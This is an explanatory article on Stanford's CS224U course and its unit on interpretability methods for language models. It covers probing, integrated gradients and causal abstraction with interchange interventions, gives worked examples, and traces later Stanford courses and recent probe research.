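# Stanford CS224U, Natural Language Understanding, and its unit on analysis methods

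## The course, its public materials and its case for looking inside models

CS224U, Natural Language Understanding, is a Stanford University course about building computer systems that handle the meaning of human language, and about testing whether they do. Christopher Potts, a linguist, taught it to undergraduates and graduate students from 2012 to 2023. One of its units, on analysis methods, addresses the narrower problem of how a model arrives at an answer. A modern language model consists of a very large number of learned numerical weights, and nobody can work out its process just by reading them.

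The unit teaches three ways to study what happens inside a model. Probing trains a small classifier to predict some property, such as part of speech, from the model's internal states. Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input, or each internal unit, contributed to an output. Intervention-based methods alter the internal states and record the effect on the output. The main example of these is causal abstraction, which Potts developed with Atticus Geiger and others.

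### History and audience

The course predates Potts's involvement. Jurafsky's *Previous Courses* lists it for winter 2006, for autumn 2007 with Chris Manning and for winter 2010 with Bill MacCartney. Potts's *Teaching* lists eleven on-campus runs between winter 2012 and spring 2023, the first nine with MacCartney and the last two alone. It lists no later campus runs through the 2024–25 academic year, and in July 2026 the course website still showed the Stanford schedule for spring 2023. Potts also lists XCS224U, an online version from the Stanford Center for Professional Development, first for spring 2020 and last for autumn 2024.

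The two teachers, Potts and Jurafsky, both list the course as LINGUIST 188 and 288, as does Stanford's *Linguistics*, the department's chapter of the 2020–21 university bulletin. In the department's numbering, 100-level courses are for undergraduates and those from 200 up are mainly for graduate students. Some other listings give 388 instead of 288, which is probably an error.

The course's content changed substantially between 2014 and 2023. In 2014 Stanford's catalogue listed word senses, thematic roles, anaphora and coherence relations among the topics, and students needed some formal logic to enrol. By 2023 the course began with transformers, the neural-network design behind current language models. In Stanford's *Course Overview, Part 2* (2023), Potts says the course used to spend two weeks on the older ways of representing words that he covers in one slide.

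The 2023 term began with three units, each with a programming assignment and a "bake-off", a contest in which students' systems label the same unseen data. Students then worked on a research project in stages, writing a literature review, an experimental protocol and a paper. Potts calls the project the most important part of the course. The analysis unit falls in this second half, and he recommends its methods to students for the analysis sections of their papers.

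### What is public, and what it is good for

Most of the teaching material is public. The dated schedules for 2021, 2022 and 2023 are the best record of what Potts taught and when, and they also list the readings. The slides give definitions, and the recorded lectures add the reasoning that connects them. Potts explains in *Introduction and course overview* that by 2022 the core content was on YouTube, with notebooks for hands-on work. Machine transcripts of the 2023 recordings are easy to search but unreliable on names. One has "Froeder and Pilishin" for the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn.

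The course materials include two notebooks for readers who want to run the methods. Potts (2022) wrote one on integrated gradients, the attribution method that the unit favours, and compares it with a simpler rule that multiplies each input by its gradient. The notebook is labelled "experimental extension" and relies on Captum, an attribution library for the PyTorch framework. Its saved output shows versions of Captum and PyTorch from around 2022, so a reader may need to install old releases to reproduce it. The Stanford schedule for 2022 links the second notebook, on interchange intervention training, which uses small tasks about whether two things are equal.

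A podcast also grew out of the 2022 class, whose schedule includes eight live conversations with researchers, and Potts continued it afterwards. Potts, in *CS224U*, describes an episode with Sam Bowman on benchmarks, adversarial testing, the dangers of claiming too much or too little for language models, and AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Bowman earned a doctorate under Potts in 2016. The episode is useful background on why people who build language benchmarks came to worry about safety, but it does not teach a method.

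The public cannot access the quizzes, which enrolled students take through Stanford's Canvas system, or the collection of exemplary student papers, but a separate list of published projects is open. The larger limitation is that the reading list stops in spring 2023, so it misses much of interpretability research, the study of how models work internally.

### Three years of changes to the unit

In 2021 the analysis material was five short videos, all scheduled for 19 May, about two weeks before classes ended. The Stanford schedule lists an overview, two videos on adversarial testing and training (testing or training models on deliberately difficult examples), one on probing and one on feature attribution. The last quiz of the term was due the same day.

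The next year "Analysis methods" became a named unit running from 2 to 18 May. It also covered evaluation metrics and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The new material was a video on causal abstraction and the notebook on interchange intervention training. In the overview slides, *Analysis methods in NLP*, Potts divides the subject into behavioural evaluation, meaning the two adversarial topics, and structural evaluation, meaning probing and attribution. His outline does not yet include causal abstraction.

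In 2023 Potts made behavioural evaluation a separate unit, with the term's third programming assignment, on whether models can recombine familiar words and phrases in new grammatical positions. The analysis unit followed, over three class meetings from 8 to 15 May, and now covered only structural methods. Geiger is first author of three of its seven listed readings. The final lecture, Stanford's *Analysis NLU, Part 5* (2023), presents distributed alignment search, a refinement of causal abstraction that Potts describes as brand new. The schedule lists a quiz and the literature review alongside the unit, but no programming assignment. The literature review was part of each student's own project, so the quiz was the only listed graded work on the unit's content.

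The additions of 2022 and 2023 came largely from Potts's research group. In *Group*, Potts lists Geiger twice, for an undergraduate honours thesis in 2019 and for a linguistics doctorate in 2023, with the Stanford philosopher Thomas Icard as co-chair. Students in those years learned about new research from the people who had done it, and their account of the field came from Potts, who acknowledges having a favourite approach.

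### Layers and representations

All three methods examine the same parts of a language model. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers often hundreds or thousands long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which uses weights fixed during training to compute a new vector for every token position from the vectors of the layer below. The computation at one position can draw on other positions, so the vector for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. The last layer's vectors determine the output.

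A representation is the vector that the network computes at some internal point for a given input. Answering a student, Potts gave the example of the vector at "layer three, column four" of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. That vector might encode whether a word refers to something animate. Nobody wrote that category into BERT, so if it is there, BERT learned it during training, and its location is unlabeled.

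### The even and odd detectors

Potts uses a story about programs that tell even numbers from odd ones to explain why it is worth looking inside a model when one could simply test it. The story appears first in the behavioural unit, in Stanford's *Behavioral Eval of NLU Models, Pt 2* (2023), and again at the start of the analysis unit, in Stanford's *Analysis Methods for NLU, Part 1* (2023).

Potts presents a program that takes a number written in words and answers "even" or "odd". It answers correctly for four, twenty-one, thirty-two, thirty-six and sixty-three. Potts then shows that the program is a lookup table with exactly those five entries and a default answer of "odd" for everything else, so it gets twenty-two wrong.

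A second program gets twenty-two right, as well as five, eighty-nine and fifty-six. It splits its input at the spaces and looks up only the last word. That is a good idea, since the last word of an English numeral determines whether the number is even. But the table is incomplete and the default is again "odd", so the program gets sixteen wrong. The default also hides the gaps from testers, because odd numbers missing from the table still get the correct answer.

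A third program passes every test so far. Further tests could turn up a wrong answer, but they cannot show that the program is right for every number anyone could write out, because they cover only finitely many. Potts points out that in both earlier cases the tester learned which input to try by reading the program.

This is the old problem of induction, but the lectures omit a qualification, which is that tests can support statistical claims. If the test inputs are a random sample of what a system will meet in use, then n correct answers out of n rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above roughly 3/n when n is large. With 300 correct answers out of 300, the upper limit is about 1%. With five out of five, it is 45%, so the test provides almost no information. A 1% limit is low enough for many products, but not where a single rare failure would be very damaging. The calculation also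 fails if the inputs in use differ from the sample. Potts has this situation in mind, since a deployed system will meet things that its designers never thought of.

Potts then applies the point to claims people want to certify about language models, such as that a model is free of harmful social bias, safe in a given setting, or fit for a given use. Behavioural testing can refute any of these claims, but Potts holds that it can't establish them and that guarantees have to come from knowing the model's mechanism.

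Even when a model fails a behavioural test, the score alone doesn't show whether the fault lies in the model or in its training data. The behavioural lecture's example is MoNLI, a set of inference problems about negation from Potts's group. "Pizza was served" entails "food was served", but negation reverses the direction, so "the children are not holding plants" entails "the children are not holding flowers". After training on a standard inference dataset, BERT did extremely well on the problems without negation and scored close to zero on those with it, apparently because it ignored the word "not". The fault lay in the training data, where negation was rare. After a little extra training on negated examples, BERT did very well on them and kept its accuracy on the original task, so the low score did not mean that transformers are unable to learn negation.

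The detectors were short programs that anyone could read, so they do not show that looking inside a neural network supplies the missing guarantee. Potts concedes that real models are nothing like these programs and compares them to a huge array of birds' nests with no symbols in them. Yet he also tells the class that the mess is only apparent and that the best models have found systematic solutions. He has not shown this at this stage of the unit, and researchers still disagree about how far interpretability can show it.

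According to the course overview, an explanation of a model should use concepts that a person can reason with and should be faithful to the model. It is easy to meet only one of these requirements. A list of matrix multiplications is perfectly faithful but doesn't help anyone understand the model, while an appealing story about the model may be false.

### The scorecard

Potts turns this standard into three questions for each method. Does it characterise representations, that is, does it tell us what information they carry? Does it support claims about what causes the model's behaviour? And does it offer a path to better models? The opening lecture gives these marks:

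| Method | Characterises representations | Supports causal claims | Path to better models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Feature attribution | Faintly | Yes, for some methods | Not discussed |
| Interventions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Probing may find that a vector encodes animacy even though the model never uses that information. Attribution has the reverse problem, since it may give a neuron an importance score of 0.3 without showing what the neuron represents. In the course's table comparing the methods, interventions get a smiling face in every column. Potts tells students that he favours interventions and has worked on them most deeply.

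The three questions are reasonable, but a user of these methods might also ask how much a researcher has to guess in advance. Attribution would do well on that question because it assigns scores without any prior theory of the task, whereas causal abstraction starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm that the model follows. In the closing lecture, Potts says the three smiling faces are justified, then immediately presents distributed alignment search as a way past "crucial limitations" of causal abstraction as the course had taught it until then.

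### After 2023

After the campus course stopped, its analysis unit continued in CS224N, Stanford's more basic course on language processing with neural networks. Jing Huang lectured on the subject there in 2025, using slides adapted from CS224U. The slides, titled *Model Analysis and Interpretability*, keep the order of the 2023 units: the limits of behavioural testing, then probing, attribution and causal intervention. Huang replaces the even and odd detectors with a cycle familiar to researchers, in which someone builds a hard benchmark, new models solve it, and simple variations then cause those models to fail. In one example from 2017, a system reads a passage about Nikola Tesla and correctly answers that he moved to Prague in 1880. When the passage also includes an irrelevant sentence about someone called Tadakatsu moving to Chicago in 1881, the system answers Chicago.

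Huang also states a premise that Potts leaves mostly implicit: a model will succeed at a generalisation task if and only if it has acquired a mechanism that implements a "correct" algorithm for the task. The quotation marks are Huang's, and the strength of the claim depends on what the word means. The claim is close to a tautology if any procedure that yields the right answers counts as correct, but it is a substantial assumption about how neural networks learn if "correct" means something like the procedure a person would write down.

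The scorecard keeps two columns, representations and causal inference, and drops the question about improving models. Huang adds some evidence for keeping the two separate, from a 2023 study that tested 300 explanations of individual neurons in GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 had written the explanations and scored them as high-confidence. They were mediocre at predicting when the neurons become active, with an F1 score of 0.56 (1 is perfect). When the researchers intervened on the neurons to test whether they played the causal role the explanations implied, the result was about the same as for a random baseline.

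A full course, CS221M (Mechanistic Interpretability), followed in spring 2026, taught by Icard, Geiger, Huang and Amir Zur. Geiger was by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, and Zur had written an undergraduate honours thesis under Potts, who returned to give a guest lecture on 4 May. More than 200 people applied, far more than the staff had expected. According to Stanford's course page, the course will likely run again in spring 2027.

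The balance of topics has shifted considerably since 2023. Behavioural analysis, once a unit with its own assignment, shares one CS221M session with input attribution, and probing has one session. Six sessions cover causal methods and interventions, including one on the theory of causal abstraction and one on automated search, which now assigns reading on distributed alignment search (DAS) and a successor, boundless DAS. Steering (changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations), causal mediation analysis and the design of counterfactual inputs each get a session, though the 2023 unit lists none of them. The course description also names sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The CS221M schedule does not include interchange intervention training, the basis for the scorecard's claim about better models.

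Assessment has become more practical. Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus* assigns 25% of the grade to participation and 75% to a final project, in which students reimplement the work behind one key figure of a published paper and explain it clearly enough for a classmate to follow. Outsiders can use many of the slides and interactive notebooks through links in the schedule. The staff did not record the lectures in the first half of the course, so the 2023 screencasts remain this group's fullest recorded introduction to probing, attribution and causal abstraction.

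## Probing and feature attribution

### How a probe works

In Stanford's *Analysis Methods for NLU, Part 2* (2023), Potts breaks probing into steps. The researcher states a hypothesis about what information the network encodes, chooses a labelled dataset as a proxy for that information, picks a site in the network and trains a small classifier, the probe, on the vectors at that site. The network's own weights don't change. The network only produces a vector for each example, and these vectors, paired with the examples' labels, form the probe's training set of perhaps tens of thousands of pairs. The better the probe predicts the labels of new examples, the stronger the evidence for the hypothesis.

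Huang applies this to prompts asking whether an item costs between two amounts, such as $10.20 and $18.70. The hypothesis is that the model computes the difference between the item's price and each limit. A linear probe predicts whether the lower limit is below the price with over 95% accuracy on held-out prompts, and Huang concludes that the model very probably encodes the difference. The result supports a weaker claim, because the probe's label has only two values. The probe could get the same score on a model that encoded only which number was larger.

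### The order of BERT's layers

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) is the early study of BERT that Potts calls foundational. It probed the frozen model for eight kinds of linguistic label, including parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information it used about the rest of the sentence had to come through BERT.

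For each task they trained a series of probes. The starting one saw only layer 0, the word vectors before any context enters, and each later one could draw on one more layer, up to all 24 in the larger BERT. If Δ(ℓ) is the gain in score from adding layer ℓ, the "expected layer" for a task is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), summing from ℓ = 1 to the top layer

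Parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Engineers used to chain separate programs together in roughly this order, which explains the paper's title. The 12-layer BERT showed the same general ordering.

The stages overlap a great deal. Layer 0 alone was enough for 89% of the part-of-speech tags, and for many tasks most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, which Tenney and colleagues attribute to shallow shortcuts that resolve the easy cases. Individual sentences did not always follow the order either. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto a city, and switched to a sports team only at layers where they had identified Toronto as the one being smoked. According to *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021), context length partly explains a task's expected layer, so a task may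 look "late" because its examples span more text rather than because of its linguistic level.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe is a supervised model in its own right, and with enough capacity and data it could learn to tag parts of speech from almost any vectors that identify the words. High accuracy might then reflect the probe more than the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, with roughly the same frequencies, and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. Grammar is no help with such a control task, so the probe has to memorise a tag for every word. Then:

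selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a pretrained network from 2018. The multilayer probes in the table have one hidden layer.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

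The large probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 on random ones. When the task was to predict which word each word depends on, the large probe did better on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). The usual remedy is dropout, which switches off random units during training, but it did not reliably help. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

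Low selectivity shows that a probe can memorise, but not that it did so on the real task. Critics also doubt that the control task is a fair comparison. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser, which is quite unlike what language requires.

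The prompt-based probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe tested, although other experiments in the paper pointed the opposite way. The paper proposes that the representations help with the control task too. If the control score depended only on the probe, it should be equally high with any representations. Hewitt and Liang themselves suggest that ELMo's first layer makes word identity easier to read off, and a probe needs word identity to memorise a tag for each word. Selectivity is therefore a good guide for choosing between probes on one representation, but a poorer measure of what the representation encodes. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, which is too strong.

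### The addition network

Even an ideal probe can't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Potts shows this with a small network that takes three numbers, x, y and z, and always outputs their sum. The inputs feed three hidden units, L1, L2 and L3, and the output is a weighted sum of those units. One hypothesis is that the network adds x and y to get an intermediate value S1, copies z into a variable w, and then adds S1 and w. Probes appear to confirm this, since L1 perfectly encodes z and L2 perfectly encodes x + y. But L2 has no effect on the output, because its output weight is zero.

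Potts prints all the weights in an earlier version of the example, which numbers the units differently. The three hidden units compute x + y, x + y + z and z, with output weights of 0, 1 and 0. For inputs 1, 2 and 3, the hidden values are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. Probes would find both pieces of the supposed algorithm, each in a unit with no effect on the output, while the network adds all three numbers in one step.

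Tenney and colleagues gave a similar warning about BERT, writing that observing a pattern "does not tell us how it is used". Unsupervised probes, which typically have no weights of their own, avoid the memorising problem but can still find information that the network doesn't use. Training a network so that one unit encodes z and another encodes x + y doesn't solve this either, because the output could still bypass both units. The example doesn't show how often the inference from "encoded" to "used" fails in networks that people train in practice.

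### Probes on current models

Researchers still use probes widely, often to detect properties of a model's output that users or operators want to know about. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe that separates true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. Such figures usually come from test data that resembles the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier truth probes failed on simple negated statements, perhaps because they had learned features that only correlated with truth in the training set. The study therefore prioritizes how well its probes transfer to new kinds of data.

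The main difficulty now is getting probes to work on data unlike their training data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) found that probes for language learners' proficiency did not transfer to collections of writing they had not been trained on. Probes that estimate whether a model will answer correctly do better. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they transfer reasonably well between datasets in one domain, especially mathematics, but not consistently between domains, such as from factual questions to mathematics. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes for Google's Gemini models perform poorly on long contexts and multi-turn conversations.

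The preference for simple probes can also leave information undetected. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether it would succeed. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing. In ordinary use, nonlinear probes added little or nothing. When OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, the linear probe scored 0.64 and the nonlinear one 0.76, so some of the information was there in a form that a linear probe missed. However, at high reasoning effort, nonlinear probes deteriorated more than linear ones at predicting the rate of success.

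Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to new kinds of shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes outscored this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, and all 50 had positive selectivity.

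Potts's causal objection matters less if a probe is used only to flag problems. The probe can be useful even if the model ignores the information the probe detects, as long as the correlation holds in deployment. The objection applies fully when someone uses the probe to explain why the model behaved as it did.

### From gradients to integrated gradients

Feature attribution approaches the problem from the output. The simplest version in the course, gradient-times-input, multiplies the value of a feature by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes:

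score for feature i = xᵢ × ∂M(x)/∂xᵢ

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposes conditions that any good attribution method should meet. Sensitivity requires that if two inputs differ in a single feature and the model gives them different predictions, that feature gets a non-zero score. For example, if a model labels [1, 0, 1] positive and [1, 1, 1] negative, the middle feature must get a non-zero score. Implementation invariance requires that two models with the same output for every input get the same scores, even if they work differently inside.

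Gradient-times-input fails sensitivity on a model with one input:

M(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. Although the output differs between x = 0 and x = 2, the model's only feature gets a score of 0 at both points. At x = 0 the score is 1 × 0 = 0 because the input is zero, and at x = 2 it is 0 × 2 = 0 because the curve is flat there.

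Integrated gradients avoids this by looking at the whole route. It takes a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line from there to the real input x, and averages the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂M(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second. The average gradient is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the change in output. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. Potts (2022) includes a short hand-written version, which returns 1 with 50 steps. It has a misplaced bracket, so it is correct only for a baseline of zero. The Captum function in the same notebook doesn't have this error.

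### Choosing a baseline and an output

The choice of baseline can change the score completely. With a baseline of 1 instead of 0, the model's output is constant along the whole path to x = 2, so the score drops from 1 to 0 for the same model and input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives an output near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image or, for text, word vectors of all zeros. They report that zero vectors work well, even though these do not correspond to any real text. For the course's main language example, the notebook uses a sequence of padding tokens, the filler added to make inputs the same length.

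A classifier has one output for each label, so the researcher must also choose which output to explain. Stanford's *Analysis Methods for NLU, Part 3* (2023) shows a deliberately under-trained classifier whose attributions for the true labels look quite different from those for the predicted labels. Potts sees no general reason to prefer either set of labels and asks students to say which they used.

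The language example uses a version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, that classifies the sentiment of tweets. The test sentences include "They said it would be great, and they were right" and the same sentence ending in "wrong". Potts computes attributions with respect to the true label. "Great" scores highly in the positive sentences and "wrong" in the negative ones. In one case "said" scores higher than "great", which suggests to him that the model has learned how a reporting verb affects the praise that follows it. The model misclassifies one sentence, "They said it would be stellar, and they were incorrect", but "incorrect" still counts towards the negative label.

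He finds the overall picture reassuring, but the evidence is weak. The scores measure importance, and the explanation of what "said" does comes from a linguist who already knows how reporting verbs work. For the sentence the model got wrong, the scores measure importance for "negative", a label the model did not choose. Replacing "said" with other verbs and recording the outputs would be a more direct test.

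### Does integrated gradients give causal guarantees?

In the same lecture, Potts says that integrated gradients can score any neuron in the network and that the method gives "causal guarantees" about the neuron's effect on behaviour. He ends by calling attribution a "heuristic method", which is a more accurate description.

Integrated gradients always gives a score of zero to a feature that the output never depends on, so L2 in the addition network would score zero, and attribution avoids the probe's mistake. The method also satisfies completeness, which means that the scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Potts (2021), in *Causal abstractions of neural networks*, illustrates this with a network that adds 3, 4, 6 and 2. Two hidden units hold 7 and 8, and integrated gradients gives them those values as scores. Because this network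 is linear, each unit's score is also its causal effect on the output, so setting the unit that holds 7 to zero would lower the output by 7.

In nonlinear networks, a feature can get a score of zero even though changing it would change the output. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Along the straight path from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller number, so it gets the full score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. But setting x₂ to zero would cut the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley method, which averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change from their baseline values, gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

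Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) proved a general result about this worry in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For moderately rich model classes, such as neural networks, any attribution method that is complete and linear can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores. Integrated gradients and the Shapley-based method SHAP are both complete and linear.

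In the one-input model, completeness fixes the score at M(x) − M(x′), so the score depends only on the outputs at the two ends of the path. M(x) rises to 1 and stays there. Another function could start at the same value, rise to 3 at x = 1, and fall back to 1 at x = 2. Both get a score of 1 at x = 2, although a small increase in x leaves the first unchanged and lowers the second. The plain gradient at x = 2 distinguishes them because it measures only local change, which is also why it fails sensitivity.

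Bilodeau and colleagues allow exceptions for linear models and for very small changes to the input. As an alternative to attribution, they propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. Defenders of attribution can fairly reply that the theorem covers a broad class of models, and that trained networks may not fail as badly as the worst models in that class. They can also point to cases where attribution helped uncover a problem. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that a chemistry network gave some atoms in a molecule identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms. They inspected the network and found that its architecture was not fully combining its atom and atom-pair features.

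*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, in a separate theorem checked in Lean, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. If a dataset lists height in both inches and centimetres, for example, two equally accurate models might rely on different columns, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when someone retrains. The paper proposes averaging over an ensemble of models, which helps a scientist who wants to know which features matter in the data but does not explain any individual model.

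Implementation invariance also prevents attribution to inputs from revealing which algorithm a network follows. A network that adds x, y and z in one step and a network that computes x + y first have the same outputs, so their inputs must get the same scores. For inputs of 1, 2 and 3 and a baseline of zero, the scores are 1, 2 and 3 in both cases. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that attributions must ignore every aspect of the implementation. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they had not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

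Potts instead attributes the output to hidden units, which distinguishes the two networks. In the one-step network, the unit holding x + y + z scores 6 and the others score 0. In the network that works in steps, S1 and w score 3 each. A probe could then suggest what each unit represents, but even together the two methods can't establish that the output depends on the information the probe found. In a language model, a vector with hundreds of dimensions may encode animacy and strongly affect the output, even though its effect comes entirely from something else it encodes.

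## Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

### The recipe, worked on the addition network

Causal abstraction tests whether a network uses the information that a probe finds. Stanford's *Analysis NLU, Part 4* (2023) describes three steps. First, the researcher writes a causal model, a small program with named variables, to express a hypothesis about how the network works. Second, the researcher pairs those variables with sets of neurons, which is called an alignment. Third, the researcher tests the alignment with interchange interventions. These involve running the network on a base input and a source input, copying the values of the aligned neurons from the source run into the base run, and letting the base run finish. The same swap in the causal model gives the output expected under the hypothesis.

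Potts works this through on the network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is again that it computes S1 = x + y, copies z into w, and adds S1 and w. The causal model gives these values:

| Run of the causal model | S1 | w | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 3, 5) | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Source (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Base, with S1 copied from the source | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Base, with w copied from the source | 4 | 6 | 10 |

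If the hidden unit L3 plays the role of S1, copying its value from the source run must change the network's output from 9 to 14. If L1 plays the role of w, copying its value must change the output to 10. If L2 plays no role, copying its value must leave the output at 9 for any source input.

The earlier version of this network, which adds all three numbers in one step, fails the test. Copying its x + y unit leaves the output at 9 because that unit has an output weight of zero. Copying the unit that holds the total gives 15. No single unit gives 14 when copied, so the interventions rule out a hypothesis that probes seemed to confirm.

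A single match proves little. With (4, 5, 5) as the source, the causal model still predicts 14 after swapping S1, but a unit holding the total of all three numbers would also give 14. Agreement on every possible pair of inputs would prove that L3 and L1 play the roles of S1 and w, and the researcher could then reason about the causal model instead of the network. But there are infinitely many triples of numbers, so a finite set of interventions leaves some pairs untested. Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts limit the inputs to the digits 0 to 9 in their version of the example. A computer can check the resulting 1,000 inputs and million ordered pairs for each variable, but researchers can't check every pair of English sentences.

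Finding an alignment to test is also hard, since any set of neurons could be the right one. In a post for the Stanford AI Lab, Potts's group recommends using the unit's other two methods to narrow the search. In the addition network, attribution might rule out L2, and a probe might point to L3 as the likely location of S1.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Real networks almost never match a causal model perfectly, so researchers need a score for partial success. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define one. For a base b, a source s and a variable V:

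IntInv(M, b, s, V) = the output of M on b when V is set to the value it takes on s

Let C be the causal model, N the network and Π(V) the neurons aligned with V. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of matching outputs over a set D of input pairs:

IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[ IntInv(C, b, s, V) = IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)) ], summing over the pairs (b, s) in D

The term 1[…] is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise. If D contains every pair of inputs and IIA is 1, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network for that variable. If base and source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy.

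A network can have perfect accuracy and still score below 100% on IIA. The paper's example computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden units are h1 = 0.45p + 0.05q and h2 = 0.05p + 0.5q, and it outputs "true" if h1 + h2 − 1 is above zero. It is right on all four inputs. The causal model has one variable for p, aligned with h1, and one for q, aligned with h2. With (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, copying the variable for p gives the causal model two true values, so it outputs "true". The same intervention on the network copies h1, which gives 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, so the network outputs "false". Over all 32 interventions, 16 for each variable, IIA is 81.25%.

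That score is less impressive than it sounds, because only 8 of the 32 interventions should change the output, and the network gets just 4 of those right. Two units with no effect on the output would score 75%, because the output should stay the same in the other 24. This is why Potts tells students to check how many of their interventions should change the output. IIA depends heavily on which pairs the researcher samples, and a sample in which most swaps should do nothing will make almost any alignment look better than it is.

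The newer Stanford course, CS 221M, turns this advice into three criteria in *designing counterfactuals for causal abstraction*. The base and source should have different values for the variable, the swap should change the output, and no other hypothesis should predict the same result. The slides use a task with four items, A to D. The variable E records whether A equals B, F records whether C equals D, and the output is "true" if E and F agree. For the base (1, 1, 2, 3), a source such as (5, 8, 13, 21) has a different value for E but the same value for F. Copying E from the source into the base should therefore change the output from false to true, while copying F should leave it unchanged.

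This pair still doesn't rule out that the location stores the final answer instead of E. When F is the same in both inputs, swapping E should always produce the source's output, so a location that stored the final answer would pass. Pairs that also differ in F would rule this out, but they cannot separate E from F. A convincing test therefore needs both types of pair.

IIA can also be higher than the network's accuracy on the task, because a value copied from another run sometimes puts the network in a better state than its own computation did. In one of the image experiments described below, a network scored 0% on the test set but had an IIA of 20.6%.

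### Entailment, negation and quantifiers

The first experiment of this type used MoNLI, the set of inference problems about negation from the behavioural unit. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduced its 2,678 examples, each made by replacing one noun in a sentence with a more general or more specific one. The noun falls under "not" in 1,202 of them. BERT scored 94.4% on examples without negation but 2.2% on those with it. Extra training raised its score on negated examples to 90.0%, even for nouns left out of that training. Three other models also learned negation, scoring 93.5% to 96.2%, but unlike BERT they lost much of their accuracy on the original task. ESIM, an older network that compares the two sentences word by word, fell from 87.9% to 56.9%.

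The causal model is a four-line program. It stores the relation between the two nouns in a variable called *lexrel*, reverses the relation if the sentence contains "not", and returns the result. In *Inducing Interpretable Causal Structures in Neural Networks*, Potts (2022) shows that the program correctly treats "Pizza was not served" as not entailing "Food was not served".

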